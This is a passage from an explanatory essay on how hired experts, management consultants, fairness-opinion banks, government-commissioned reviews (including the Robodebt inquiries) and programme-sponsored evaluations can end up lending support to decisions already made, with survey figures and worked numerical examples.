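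A single expert chosen by the court carries a different risk, because a wrong opinion may go unchallenged. In the Picasso example, an expert drawn by lot has a 16% chance of siding with the minority, so the court gets the wrong answer 16% of the time if the majority is right and 84% of the time if the majority is wrong. In the latter case, experts chosen by the parties would at least have let the jury hear the minority's case.

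Which system makes fewer mistakes depends on how much juries learn from hearing both sides. If hearing opposing experts leaves the jury guessing, and so right half the time, a single expert picked at random does better whenever the majority of experts is more likely to be right than wrong. If hearing both experts' reasons lets the jury reach the right answer 70% of the time, the single expert does better only if the majority is right more than 79% of the time. Party-chosen experts are therefore easiest to defend where a layperson can follow the reasoning and specialists are often wrong, and harder to defend where jurors cannot read the evidence themselves, as with an X-ray.

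## Consultants hired to support a decision already made

When a company hires management consultants, its managers choose the consultants, write the brief and decide who reads the report, and there is rarely an opponent who can cross-examine it. The managers can use this freedom to get support for a decision they have already made.

Researchers call this use of consultants legitimation. It is aimed at the people who could obstruct the decision, such as the board, the staff or a trade union.

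### What the client is paying for

A client may hire consultants for new knowledge, outside confirmation or cover against blame. Suppose a director locks the consultants' report in a desk drawer. The director could still act on any new knowledge in it, but outside confirmation would be worthless because it works only on people who hear about it. Cover against blame might not matter for years, until the decision went wrong and the director took out the report to show that experts had agreed.

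According to Firsthand's *Who Hires Consultants, and Why?*, a guide for job seekers, many people in a company may already see the right solution, but an outsider's agreement makes it politically easier to carry out. The guide also describes companies that want to cut staff, bring in consultants who recommend cuts, and then blame them for the layoffs. This is industry lore rather than research, but it shows that the practice is known within the trade.

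One project can provide all three. A consultant surveyed by Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) for *What Does Consulting Do?* said that consultants often recommend ideas that some of the client's staff already have, and help by presenting them coherently to the decision-makers. Such ideas are still new to the board. A company that has firmly decided to close a plant may also need advice on how to do it. The consultants' report then legitimizes the decision and gives the company new knowledge about how to carry it out.

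### Why legitimation is hard to observe

Most consultancies are closely held partnerships that keep their client lists secret, and clients seldom announce that they have hired one. Bijnens and colleagues note that there is little evidence even on who within a firm decides to hire consultants. Outsiders rarely see the brief or the early drafts, so they can't tell whether the consultants changed their advice to suit the client.

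Consultants may agree with management because the managers are right, because the managers chose consultants who were likely to agree, or because the consultants gave way to keep the client. Even someone who had read every draft might not be able to tell which. Researchers who study auditors can check clean opinions against later bankruptcies, but there is no such test for a reorganisation, because nobody sees how the company would have done without it.

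To identify legitimation confidently, a researcher would need to know when the managers made their decision and what they would have done if the consultants had objected. Without such records, Bijnens and colleagues asked people who know the industry.

### What academics and consultants believe

In June and July 2025, the researchers surveyed academics who study management, productivity or related subjects, as well as current and former consultants. They kept 70 responses from academics and 37 from consultants, some incomplete. The table shows how many agreed or strongly agreed with each of three statements about consultants.

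| Statement | Academics | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| They improve productivity and help firms grow | 51% | 79% |
| Firms usually bring them in to cut costs and shift money from workers to managers and shareholders | 45% | 10% |
| They usually mainly help to carry out and legitimize tough decisions that management wanted to make anyway | 64% | 52% |

About 20% of each group disagreed with the statement on legitimation. Respondents could agree with more than one statement, and at least three in ten consultants must have agreed with both the first and the third. These consultants evidently saw no contradiction between legitimizing a decision and improving the firm.

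About half of the consultants accepted the description of their job as legitimizing other people's decisions. Their answers are more telling because this is a less flattering job than improving productivity, so they have some reason to play it down. One wrote that clients use consultants to reach agreed conclusions faster and "sell them more convincingly to stakeholders".

But so few people answered that chance alone could easily explain the 12-point gap between the two groups. Not everyone answered every question, and the consultants' percentages all fit a total of 29 people, so the 52% probably represents 15 of them. The researchers also found the consultants through a Princeton alumni network, their own contacts and referrals from those people, and only about a fifth of the people they approached responded.

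The survey statement combines helping to carry out a decision, reducing resistance to it and lending it legitimacy. A respondent might agree because they think consultants are good at carrying out difficult changes, without thinking that their reports are for show. The answers also don't show how many projects serve mainly to legitimize a decision, since respondents were asked only what is usual.

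Other answers are weak evidence of motive. When the researchers asked what typically leads a client to hire consultants, the most common choices were reorganisation (59%) and growth strategy (56%), but the options did not include winning support for an existing plan. About a quarter of the consultants said their contracts typically set no measurable target. This could be because the client wanted only an endorsement, or because it wanted strategic advice whose results are hard to measure.

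### Belgian firms that hired consultants

Because client lists are secret, Bijnens and colleagues used tax records. Belgian businesses must report how much they sell each year to every Belgian business customer, above a small minimum. The researchers used these reports for 2002 to 2023 to identify every firm that had paid any of ten large strategy consultancies. They left out the Big Four accounting firms, which also sell consulting but earn most of their money from audits, tax advice and similar work.

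Only 918 of about 287,000 firms had ever been clients, and these were mostly large. To estimate the effect of consulting, the researchers looked for firms whose spending on consultancies jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times its average over the previous three years. They could follow 296 such firms from four years before the increase to four years after.

A typical Belgian firm would be a poor comparison for these clients, so the researchers built a comparison group from firms in the same broad sector that had never hired any of the ten consultancies. They weighted these firms so that the group's average moved in parallel with the clients' average in the four years before the consultants arrived. The estimated effect was how far the two averages diverged afterward.

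Over the year of hiring and the next four years, labour productivity (value added per worker) was on average 3.6% higher than the comparison implied, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. Average wages were 2.7% higher, a more precise estimate, but some of the increase may reflect a change in who worked at the firms. Revenue, employment and profit margins showed no clear change, while dismissals rose slightly.

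The researchers warn that consulting may not have caused all of these gaps, since firms choose when to hire consultants. A new chief executive might arrive already planning to drop unprofitable products, and hire consultants the same month. The plan would not show up in the firm's earlier figures, so the weighting could not allow for it. Researchers often test this kind of comparison by checking whether the two groups moved in parallel beforehand, but that check is not available here because the weights were chosen to make the groups move in parallel.

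#### Why higher productivity does not settle the question

Legitimation could produce these results, because a decision can be good before anyone endorses it. Suppose 100 firms have each decided on a reorganisation that would raise productivity by 12%. Internal opposition would stop the change at 60 of them without consultants, but at only 30 with a supportive report. If they all hired consultants, 30 more firms would reorganise and average productivity across the 100 would be 3.6% higher, even though the consultants had contributed no ideas.

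Now suppose that all 100 firms would have reorganised anyway, that the change raises productivity by 3.6%, and that the managers wanted a report only as cover. If the comparison firms had no such plans, the clients' productivity would again rise by 3.6% relative to theirs, but the consultants would have caused none of the gain. The figure would be the same if the consultants had given each firm a new idea that raised productivity by 3.6%.

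Poor results would not have proved legitimation either, since sincere and original advice can fail.

Two randomized trials that Bijnens and colleagues cite are better evidence that consultants can supply new knowledge. Consulting raised productivity by 17% in Indian factories and by about 27% in Mexican firms. The firms that received consulting were chosen at random, so decisions that managers had already made cannot explain the difference. But these firms probably had more to learn than the typical client in a rich country, and Bijnens and colleagues tentatively explain the smaller gains in Belgium this way. Confirmation and cover could therefore make up a larger share of what Belgian clients were buying.

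The gains within Belgium were larger at firms that were initially less productive. This fits the idea that consultants pass on knowledge, since such firms have the most to learn. But these firms may also have more overdue decisions that a supportive report could unblock.

### How legitimizers try to look impartial

A report that reads like advocacy is unlikely to win over people who already suspect the consultants of working for the other side. In *Consultants as legitimizers*, Bouwmeester and van Werven (2011) examined how consultants deal with this problem. They studied four public-sector decisions, each with two consulting reports, one by a legitimizer who supported the decision and one by a devil's advocate who argued against it. They compared the arguments in each pair and interviewed the consultants who wrote them.

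The legitimizers knew that people might see them as hired guns, so they made their research methods transparent and gave a balanced set of arguments. Bouwmeester and van Werven conclude that legitimizers are less one-sided than earlier researchers had assumed, and that they try to contribute to the client's decision as well as defend it.

Transparency is more useful than balance to a sceptical reader. If the consultants publish their data and calculations, readers can check the case themselves, whatever the client's reasons for choosing those consultants. Balance is less useful because consultants can list every objection even if they were always going to support the decision. Readers who take a balanced tone as a sign of independence may trust the report more than they should.

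These four legitimizers probably had more reason than most to be careful, because each of their reports faced a rival report whose author could point out omissions and errors. Consultants who write for a company's board seldom face a rival report, and outsiders may never read their work. Bouwmeester and van Werven acknowledge that four cases may not cover all the ways legitimizers behave, and suggest studying when consultants are willing to argue more one-sidedly.

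Staff often seem to remain unconvinced by such reports. In *The paradoxical image of consultant expertise* (2015), Bouwmeester and Stiekema found that most criticism of consultants came from employees of the organisations that hired them, rather than from academics. The report is often meant to overcome employees' resistance. Some may criticise it because they stand to lose from the decision, but they also know more than most audiences about what the managers wanted before the consultants arrived.

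### Fairness opinions in takeovers

The order of events is clearer in company takeovers. Before the directors of a company being sold accept an offer, they usually obtain a fairness opinion. This is a statement, usually from an investment bank, on whether the price is fair to the shareholders. The two sides have normally negotiated the price by then, so the bank is assessing a deal that the managers already want but the board has not yet approved.

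Fairness opinions help protect directors from liability as well as confirm their decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company without properly informing themselves about its value. Fairness opinions became effectively mandatory for target companies after that ruling, according to *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019).

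Critics call the opinions rubber stamps and argue that shareholders can simply compare the offer with the share price. Defenders reply that the share price can mislead, because it may already have risen on takeover rumours and it leaves out savings that only this buyer could make by combining the two companies.

In *Do Fairness Opinion Valuations Contain Useful Information?*, Cain and Denis studied the valuations behind fairness opinions in mergers from 1998 to 2005. Banks advising the buyer valued the target at an average of 20% more than the offer, which made the deal look like a bargain for the buyer's shareholders. Banks advising the target were less optimistic, and Cain adds in his dissertation, *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers*, that their valuations were correct on average.

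Cain and Denis found no link between the accuracy of banks' valuations and whether part of their fee depended on the deal going through, though such a fee may give banks a reason to favour the deal. Cain also found that the optimism of the buyers' banks was unrelated to their ranking or to earlier dealings with either company. As with the forensic psychologists, working for one side may be enough to shift an adviser's judgement. Buyers might also choose banks that share their optimism, and a bank on a fixed fee still wants to advise on the next deal.

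Some of the apparent optimism may also be reasonable. A buyer goes ahead only if it thinks the target is worth more than the price, and the target may be worth more to that buyer than to anyone else.

The valuations contained new information for investors, since share prices responded when they became public. *Are Third-Party Fundamental Valuations Relevant in Public Company Takeovers?* likewise reports that such valuations can add valid information about a target beyond its share price. It also reports evidence that banks cater to management by rationalizing the agreed price.

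Shareholders can learn more from the valuations in a fairness opinion than from its verdict, because the valuations differ from deal to deal and the published verdict is almost always "fair". A board told that a price was unfair would probably renegotiate or drop the deal, so shareholders would seldom see an unfavourable opinion even if every bank were honest. The lack of published refusals therefore doesn't prove that banks approve everything.

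Buyers can do without a fairness opinion more easily than targets can, so their decision to get one may be informative. In *Are fairness opinions fair?*, Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009) found that 80% of targets but only 37% of buyers obtained one between 1994 and 2003. Buyers with an opinion paid a smaller premium over the market price, which is consistent with the advice helping them to bargain. Yet their shares did 2.3% worse than other buyers' shares when they announced the deal, especially if the premium was high. Investors may have suspected that managers wanted cover for a doubtful purchase. But buyers may also seek opinions mainly on deals that are hard to value, which investors would dislike anyway.

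### When outside confirmation does good

Bijnens and colleagues cite Mazzucato and Collington's *The Big Con* (2023) among works by critics who argue that consulting often legitimizes preordained decisions, or helps managers and owners at the expense of workers and the public. In the Belgian study, neither wages nor labour's share of the firms' income fell, which is evidence against the claim about workers, at least on average. The results don't settle whether consultants are often hired to legitimize preordained decisions. The study also excluded the public sector, where ministers can commission reviews of settled policies in much the same way.

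The argument for hiring consultants to legitimize a decision is that good plans sometimes need outside help. People who would lose their jobs or budgets may block a change that benefits everyone else, and staff may reject a sound idea because they distrust the manager who proposed it. One survey respondent said that consultants help with problems "too political to solve internally". If the plan is good, a report that overcomes this resistance is useful even if it contains nothing new.

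But a supportive report can also help bad plans through. How much harm this does depends on whether people resisted the plan because of its faults. Suppose 60 of 100 plans are good and 40 are bad, and each good plan gains as much as each bad one loses. With a consultant's endorsement, 90% of each kind go ahead. The result is 54 good plans and 36 bad ones, for a net gain equal to that of 18 good plans.

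If staff resist change of any kind, so that only 60% of the good plans and 60% of the bad ones would go ahead without consultants, the company would carry out 36 good plans and 24 bad ones. The net gain would be only 12, so the endorsements help. If staff can tell good plans from bad, perhaps 70% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones would go ahead without consultants. The company would then carry out 42 good plans and 12 bad ones, for a net gain of 30, and the endorsements would do harm even though most of the plans were good.

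The defence is therefore strongest when opponents are protecting their own positions, and weakest when they know something the managers don't. Managers are poor judges of which is true because they already believe in the plan. Consultants could find out by talking to the opponents, but only if the brief allows them to report that the opponents are right.

Protecting managers from blame can also do good or harm. A manager who expects to be fired if a closure goes badly may delay one the company needs, and sharing the responsibility with consultants makes the manager more willing to act. But sharing responsibility also protects a manager who never checked the figures. This risk is smaller if the consultants' reputation suffers when a plan they endorsed fails, because they then have a reason to check the figures themselves. Confidentiality weakens that incentive, since future clients may never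 learn who advised on the failed plan.

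## Government reviews commissioned to support settled policy

Critics use the term "policy-based evidence making" when ministers commission research to justify a policy they have already chosen. The phrase reverses "evidence-based policy", the idea that a government should look at the research before deciding.

The epidemiologist Michael Marmot argued in a 2004 article about alcohol, *Evidence based policy or policy based evidence?*, that people's willingness to act affects how they view the evidence. In *Managing the research imagination?* (2006), Rebecca Boden and Debbie Epstein argued more broadly that governments claim to want evidence on which to base their policies, but actually look for evidence to back up policies they already have.

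Later in 2006, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee criticised policy-based evidence making in a report on scientific advice. Its chairman, Willis (2006), told a meeting at the Royal Society that the committee had tested the government's commitment to evidence with three case studies: a European directive on electromagnetic fields, the classification of illegal drugs and the technology for identity cards. According to the news report *Govt should not ‘disguise’ policies with science*, the committee found several cases in which ministers presented a policy as evidence-based despite little or no evidence for it. Such claims are easier to expose than research commissioned to support a policy, because a critic can ask to see the evidence.

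### Three uses of research

The American sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished several ways of using research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Officials may use research to choose a solution to a problem, or as ammunition for a side they have already taken in a dispute. *Evaluation under contract*, by the LSE GV314 Group, notes that Weiss considered the second use worthy as long as everyone in the dispute could see the evidence.

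Christina Boswell's *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy, argues that an organisation may commission research to show that it is competent to make decisions in its field. The findings then matter less than having experts and appearing to listen to them.

As with second opinions, the way officials respond to an unwelcome answer helps to tell these uses apart. Officials who wanted help with a decision would reconsider it. Those who wanted support for a decision already made would keep quiet about the findings or try to change them. An agency that wanted to look competent might publish the findings and keep its policy. A single study can serve all three purposes, since officials in the same department may want different things from it.

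### Where a government can steer a review

The LSE GV314 Group, a team of staff and students at the London School of Economics, asked academics how British government departments had treated them. The team found 215 reports on research that departments had commissioned since 2005. It emailed 357 people, made up of the academics among the authors and others who had done similar work. Of these, 204 completed a questionnaire, and the team also interviewed 22 researchers. It left out commercial firms, which had not replied to its early approaches, so the results may not apply to consultants.

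A department can influence a review by choosing a sympathetic reviewer or removing an unsympathetic one. In 2009, the British home secretary dismissed David Nutt as chair of the government's advisory council on drugs after he publicly criticised the government's cannabis policy. The home secretary argued that an adviser could not also campaign against government policy. The council had already given its advice, but the dismissal could still have discouraged the next chair from speaking out.

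The type of reviewer may matter too. The LSE team judged 62% of reports by the government's own researchers to be positive, compared with 58% of those by private consultants and 52% of those by academics, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The terms of reference, which set out what the reviewer must examine, give a department more control. One interviewee's department said at the outset that the report was meant to show that a programme was cost-effective. Another researcher was running an experiment but could not use a realistic control group, so the programme could not be compared with the most important alternative, having no programme.

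Controlling the data can have a similar effect. One researcher described civil servants replacing the whole sample of case studies with one more likely to include people sympathetic to the policy. The LSE team also cites research by Salisbury and colleagues on health evaluations, where departments set budgets, deadlines and methods that could prevent a clear verdict. Evaluators had to rely on comments from the people providing the service and on general measures of satisfaction, which tend to give more flattering results than a controlled trial.

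Departments usually see a draft before publication. In one case, an official demanded extra figures because he thought they would make the programme look better. When they didn't, he wanted them removed from the report. The researcher refused, but after repeated emails and calls from the department, the figures were dropped from the executive summary.

A department can also decide when and where to publish the findings. One academic began a project under a Labour government and finished it under the coalition that followed, which "buried" the report among historical research on the department's website. The unwelcome findings may have concerned the previous government's policy, or the new ministers may have had no use for them.

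### How far the conclusions changed

Of the academics, 45% said the department had a clear idea of the precise questions they should examine. Only 17% thought officials had been in touch too much during the work. At the draft stage, 33% had received one or two requests for substantial changes to their findings, and 19% had received more than two. Of the 89 academics who had been asked for changes, 74% reached a compromise, 20% did as the department asked and 5% refused.

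The table shows how often the finished reports supported the policy.

| What happened | Reports | Supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers set the precise questions | 43 | 23% |
| Department set the questions | 80 | 50% |
| Both set them together | 44 | 57% |
| Department requested no changes to the draft | 80 | 46% |
| Requested changes, then compromised | 58 | 52% |
| Requested changes and got them | 13 | 15% |
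| Requested changes and was refused | 4 | 50% |

The LSE team concludes that setting the questions was the most effective form of pressure, and the only one with a clear statistical link to the conclusions. But departments did not assign questions at random, and may have specified them most closely for programmes they already knew well and expected to succeed. Reports with jointly agreed questions were also at least as supportive as those whose questions the department dictated, which suggests that dictation alone does not explain the link.

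The results on drafts are even harder to interpret, because departments have most reason to request changes when a draft is critical. Suppose 40 of 100 drafts support the policy and 60 criticise it. If the department requests changes only to the critical drafts and 15 of them become supportive, its pressure raises the number of supportive reports from 40 to 55. Yet only 25% of the reports it tried to change are supportive, compared with 100% of those it left alone. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing drafts with final reports.

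Many academics said they had accepted changes to the wording but refused to change the substance. This may well be true, but their reputations depend on appearing independent, so they have reason to remember it that way. Some also said that the department's research managers had protected them from the officials responsible for the policy.

These academics had much less faith in ministers, and only 4% agreed that ministers were prepared to act on social research that ran counter to their own views. A department can therefore accept an honest and critical report without changing its policy. Because the survey covered sponsored work, it could not show whether sponsored evaluations are more favourable than independent ones.

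### Robodebt

The inquiries into Robodebt, an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, show in much more detail how a government can manage advice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) made 57 recommendations and, in a sealed chapter, referred six people for further investigation. The resulting report, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), sets out the royal commission's findings about the six and disagrees with several of those findings. It concludes that two engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four did not engage in corrupt conduct.

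The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for income support policy. A computer divided each person's annual income, taken from tax records, equally among the 26 fortnights of the year and compared this average with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to prove that they had reported their earnings correctly or face a demand for repayment.

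Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no earnings for the other half. Their income for the year was $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The system would count $1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when they earned nothing.

#### The advice of 2014

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Document library* lists internal advice from the Department of Social Services (DSS), dated 18 December 2014, "stating not within legislation". DSS told the Department of Human Services that the scheme's use of income averaging would require a change in the law. The proposal that the two departments prepared for a cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, and the committee approved it.

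The unfavourable advice was lost through both deception and sincere disagreement. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a DHS manager had intentionally misled DSS officials by telling them that the revised proposal would not use averaging. It also found that at least two DSS officials must have known by the time of the cabinet decision that it would. They had come to accept that this was no different in principle from an older practice, in which staff used averages as a last resort after looking for better information. Both inquiries accepted that two of the DHS officials who developed the scheme honestly believed the same.

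#### An investigator with incomplete papers

After public criticism of the scheme, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. DSS had not chosen him, but it could still influence what information he received. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, it left the 2014 advice out of its first response to him.

DSS later sent the Ombudsman a document that combined the 2014 advice with new advice from 2017. The royal commission found that the new advice was wrong and had been influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. It also found that DSS had falsely told the Ombudsman that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that a senior DSS official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to. In April 2017, the Ombudsman decided that the scheme was operating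 in line with the law.

DHS could have asked for outside legal advice at the same time. Its chief counsel recommended a review of the whole process if the department wanted legal assurance. The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks the department did not follow this recommendation most likely because Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary in charge of the scheme, did not want to "scare the horses".

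#### The report that DHS paid for and never received

In February 2017, DHS hired the consulting firm PwC for $853,859 to review the scheme's operation and recommend improvements. A DHS official asked for changes to the draft proposal, and PwC removed its references to debt. A PwC partner later said that debt collection was never meant to be part of the project. The agreed work included asking about the legal basis of the department's rules, but not asking whether averaging produced accurate debts.

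PwC first prepared a presentation for the minister, and Malisa Golightly sent detailed comments on the drafts. Late one evening she asked for a clear statement that an online system was the right approach, "if it is PwC's view". PwC agreed 13 minutes later. She may only have wanted PwC to write down what its staff had already told her. But a PwC partner soon questioned how far the firm was "selling the message of Malisa in particular" rather than presenting its own analysis.

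By the end of May, PwC had a 106-page draft of the report its contract required. It never delivered the report, although DHS paid the full fee. Crikey (2023) reports that PwC promised to repay the money after the royal commission drew attention to it.

The two inquiries disagreed about who stopped the report. The royal commission inferred that Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, stopped it because its details would damage the department's reputation and her own. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that it was more likely Golightly, acting without Campbell. Golightly had died before either inquiry and could not give her account. Neither DHS nor PwC had any written record of the decision.

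The two commissions also disagree about how much the report would have added. The royal commission considered it far more critical than the presentation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that the minister had already heard the substance and that the purpose was to keep the findings from the public. It thought DHS feared that the report would be leaked or requested under freedom of information law. The presentation was safer because it was a confidential cabinet document.

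On either account, DHS suppressed the report, but the accounts differ on who was denied it. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions without notice on the Royal Commission into Robodebt*, a minister in the next government called the suppression a missed opportunity to stop the scheme and told Parliament that the royal commission had found an error rate of at least 27% in the draft. Publishing that figure would have helped the scheme's critics. But the draft also called the policy's overall intent sound and recommended a redesign, so it might have led to a better-run scheme that was still unlawful.

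#### A legal opinion left in draft

In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that cast doubt on the lawfulness of the Robodebt scheme. The department left the advice in draft and did not promptly tell the Department of Human Services about it. Officials can easily set aside a draft by saying that the lawyers haven't finished, even when the officials haven't asked them to finish. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that an agency which decides not to have a draft finalised should record the decision and its reasons.

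Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* quotes the royal commission's view that disclosure in August 2018 should have led DHS to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, sooner. DHS did so only a year later. In September 2019, nearly five years after DSS's own lawyers first objected, the Solicitor-General advised that the government had no proper legal basis for demanding money using averaged income alone. The government later cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected through averaging.

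### When a government may decide first

Elected governments can adopt policies without researchers' approval. A party may promise to recover more overpaid benefits because its voters think that fair, and after winning an election it can reasonably ask experts how to do it. The Foundation for Science and Technology's *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making* (2006), a summary of the meeting at the Royal Society, records Willis as saying that governments have the right to adopt policies for political reasons. But his committee objected to ministers disguising such policies as the result of scientific evidence.

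A government that openly asks for advice on carrying out its policy is doing nothing wrong, and much of PwC's work could be defended on that basis. Campbell wanted the firm to find operational problems and help fix them, which did not require an inquiry into whether the government should recover overpayments at all.

But winning an election does not make a method accurate or lawful. Ministers could choose to pursue more debts, but they could not change the law without Parliament or make a person's earnings the same every fortnight. Advisers on implementation have to be free to report that a plan will not work or is illegal. If the terms of reference exclude those questions, the advisers' silence on them is not evidence that the plan is sound.

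The defence also fails if officials mislead the people whose job is to check the decision. Voters had not authorised anyone to hide the use of averaging from the cabinet, or to keep the Ombudsman from seeing the earlier legal advice.

Confidential advice is harder to judge. Officials may be less candid if they expect every draft to become public, and a minister who has read a critical report has at least had the chance to act on it. But a government that keeps criticism private cannot expect the public to take a lack of published criticism as a sign that the policy works.

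## Favourable bias in evaluations paid for by a programme's owner

The LSE GV314 Group's survey had no independent evaluations to compare with the sponsored ones. Researchers in education, criminology and medicine have made that comparison and usually found better results when a programme's owners or designers paid for the evaluation or took part in it.

The sponsor effect is the difference in reported results between evaluations commissioned by a programme's owners or designers and independent evaluations. It can arise without bias, for example if owners pay mainly for evaluations of their best programmes.

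### What an evaluation estimates

An impact evaluation compares the outcomes of people in a programme with the outcomes they would have had without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and the National Research Council's *Improving Evaluation of Anticrime Programs* (2005) calls estimating it the most demanding part of the work. The best method is usually to choose at random who gets the programme. If 50 of 100 schools are chosen at random to use a reading programme, the scores in the other 50 show roughly what the first 50 would have scored without it.

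Studies use different tests, so evaluators often convert each result into an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If pupils on the programme average 103 points, other pupils average 100 and the standard deviation is 15, the effect size is 3/15, or 0.20. A gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

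Effect sizes from different studies are still hard to compare. If the evaluator had tested only pupils of similar ability, with a standard deviation of 10, the same three-point gain would give an effect size of 0.30. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (2026) reports that one extra word read per minute corresponded to between 0.03 and 0.55 standard deviations across 197 studies of early reading programmes in low- and middle-income countries. An owner's study could therefore report a much larger effect than an independent one even if the children had made the same progress.

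### How large the difference is

The sponsor effect matters in practice to schools in the United States. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, low-achieving schools with disadvantaged children must choose rigorously tested programmes with positive effects to receive federal improvement funds. A company with a favourable evaluation can therefore sell to schools that would otherwise have to buy a different programme.

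*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies that a programme's developer had conducted or funded with studies by independent researchers. The data came from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database of reviewed evaluations of educational programmes. An earlier version of the paper used more than 150 studies, according to the education magazine Kappan.

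Comparing the average effects found in developers' studies and independent studies could mislead, because the two groups may cover different mixes of programmes. Suppose programme A has a true effect of 0.20 and programme B has one of 0.04. If three quarters of developers' studies are of A and three quarters of independent studies are of B, the developers' average will be 0.16 and the independent average 0.08, even if every study is accurate.

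Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared studies of the same programme. On average, developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times as large as those in independent studies, after allowing for other features of the studies and programmes. They conclude in the abstract, reproduced in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), that the programmes developers evaluated "were not simply more effective". But the same programme can work better in one school than another, so the comparison does not rule out better delivery in the developers' studies.

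Criminologists found a similar pattern in 2005 when they pooled 300 randomized trials of programmes meant to stop individuals from reoffending. Evaluators with a great deal of influence over how the programme ran reported substantially larger effects than other evaluators. The same researchers also checked 50 earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). Of the twelve that had tested whether the evaluator's influence mattered, eleven found larger effects when the evaluator was influential or involved. But an evaluator can influence a programme without owning it, so these trials measure something broader than the effect of a sponsor.

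Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

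These ratios count favourable studies, while the 1.7 from education concerns the size of the effect, so they cannot be compared directly. Some of the difference the ratios show may also be legitimate, because a company that has seen early trial results is unlikely to pay for a large trial of a drug it expects to fail. Lundh and colleagues still conclude that there is an industry bias that the usual checks on a study's quality do not explain.

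### Where a favourable result can come from

#### The test

An owner can influence an evaluation's result by choosing what to measure. Suppose a vocabulary programme teaches 200 words and its developer tests pupils on 40 of them. Pupils who took the programme may do much better than others on this test but no better on a general reading test. If this explains the sponsor effect, the gap should be large on the developer's own tests and small on tests made by outsiders.

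A later analysis of the What Works Clearinghouse data covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes, according to EdCentral. The researchers separated tests made by the programme's developer or the study's authors from independent tests, and divided the independent tests into those of a whole subject and those of a narrower skill. Effects were larger on the tests that were not independent, even after the researchers allowed for study quality and programme characteristics.

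Gains on a developer's test can still be real. A child who has learned 200 words has learned something, though a general test may contain few of them. But a school would be misled if it took the results as evidence of a general improvement in reading. Academics with nothing to sell also write their own tests, so this bias is not confined to sponsored work.

#### The comparison group

A programme also looks better when it is compared with a weak alternative. For example, a tutoring company could compare its pupils with children who get no extra help rather than with children tutored by their school. Even if the evaluation were randomised and accurate, it could be of little use to a school that already offers tutoring. The sponsor effect should shrink if researchers compare only studies that used the same alternative.

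The medical evidence is at least consistent with this explanation. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between company-sponsored and other studies in how well they randomized patients or followed them up. Sponsored studies did better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). These checks assess whether researchers ran the comparison properly, but they don't assess whether the sponsor's treatment was compared with a good alternative.

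The date of a study may also matter. Ordinary services tend to improve over time, partly because their managers learn from earlier trials. If independent studies come years after the developer's, they compare the programme with better services, so its measured effect can fall even if it works as well as before.

Choosing who takes part can have a similar effect. Kappan mentions that evaluators might leave out students unlikely to benefit. A school that gives the programme to everyone should expect a smaller average gain.

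#### Results that nobody publishes

An owner can also suppress an unwelcome evaluation. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers are more likely than independent researchers to "bury" disappointing findings. Governments and foundations usually expect a report from researchers they fund, but a company that pays for a study may be free to keep it private. Wolf told The Hechinger Report that a developer might relabel a failed trial as a pilot and file it away.

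Suppression alone could produce a gap as large as the one in education. Suppose a programme's true effect is 0.10 and a developer pays for many small studies. They are accurate on average, but chance moves each result up or down with a standard error of 0.10. If the developer publishes only the half with the higher results, the published results will average about 0.18, or 1.8 times the true effect.

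If the studies were large enough to reduce the standard error to 0.03, publishing the better half would raise the average only to 0.12. So if suppression is the main cause, the sponsor effect should be largest among small studies and should shrink when researchers recover unpublished results. Wolf and colleagues recommend that evaluators register their plans before a study begins, which would make missing results easier to notice.

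Suppression can also happen within a study. If an evaluator measures reading, spelling and motivation but the developer allows only the best result into the report, readers will have no sign that anything is missing.

#### Drafts and future contracts

If owners get evaluators to soften their drafts, the wording of the report should be more favourable than its figures. Lundh and colleagues found some evidence of this in medicine. Conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with the results in company-sponsored studies as in other studies, although this estimate comes from only six papers. An evaluator may also write a generous conclusion without being asked.

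An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client at every stage, from choosing the test to writing the summary. The sponsor effect should therefore be larger for evaluators who depend on one client than for those with many clients or secure jobs, and smaller when the evaluator knows that the client will never commission another study.

### What evaluators and their clients report

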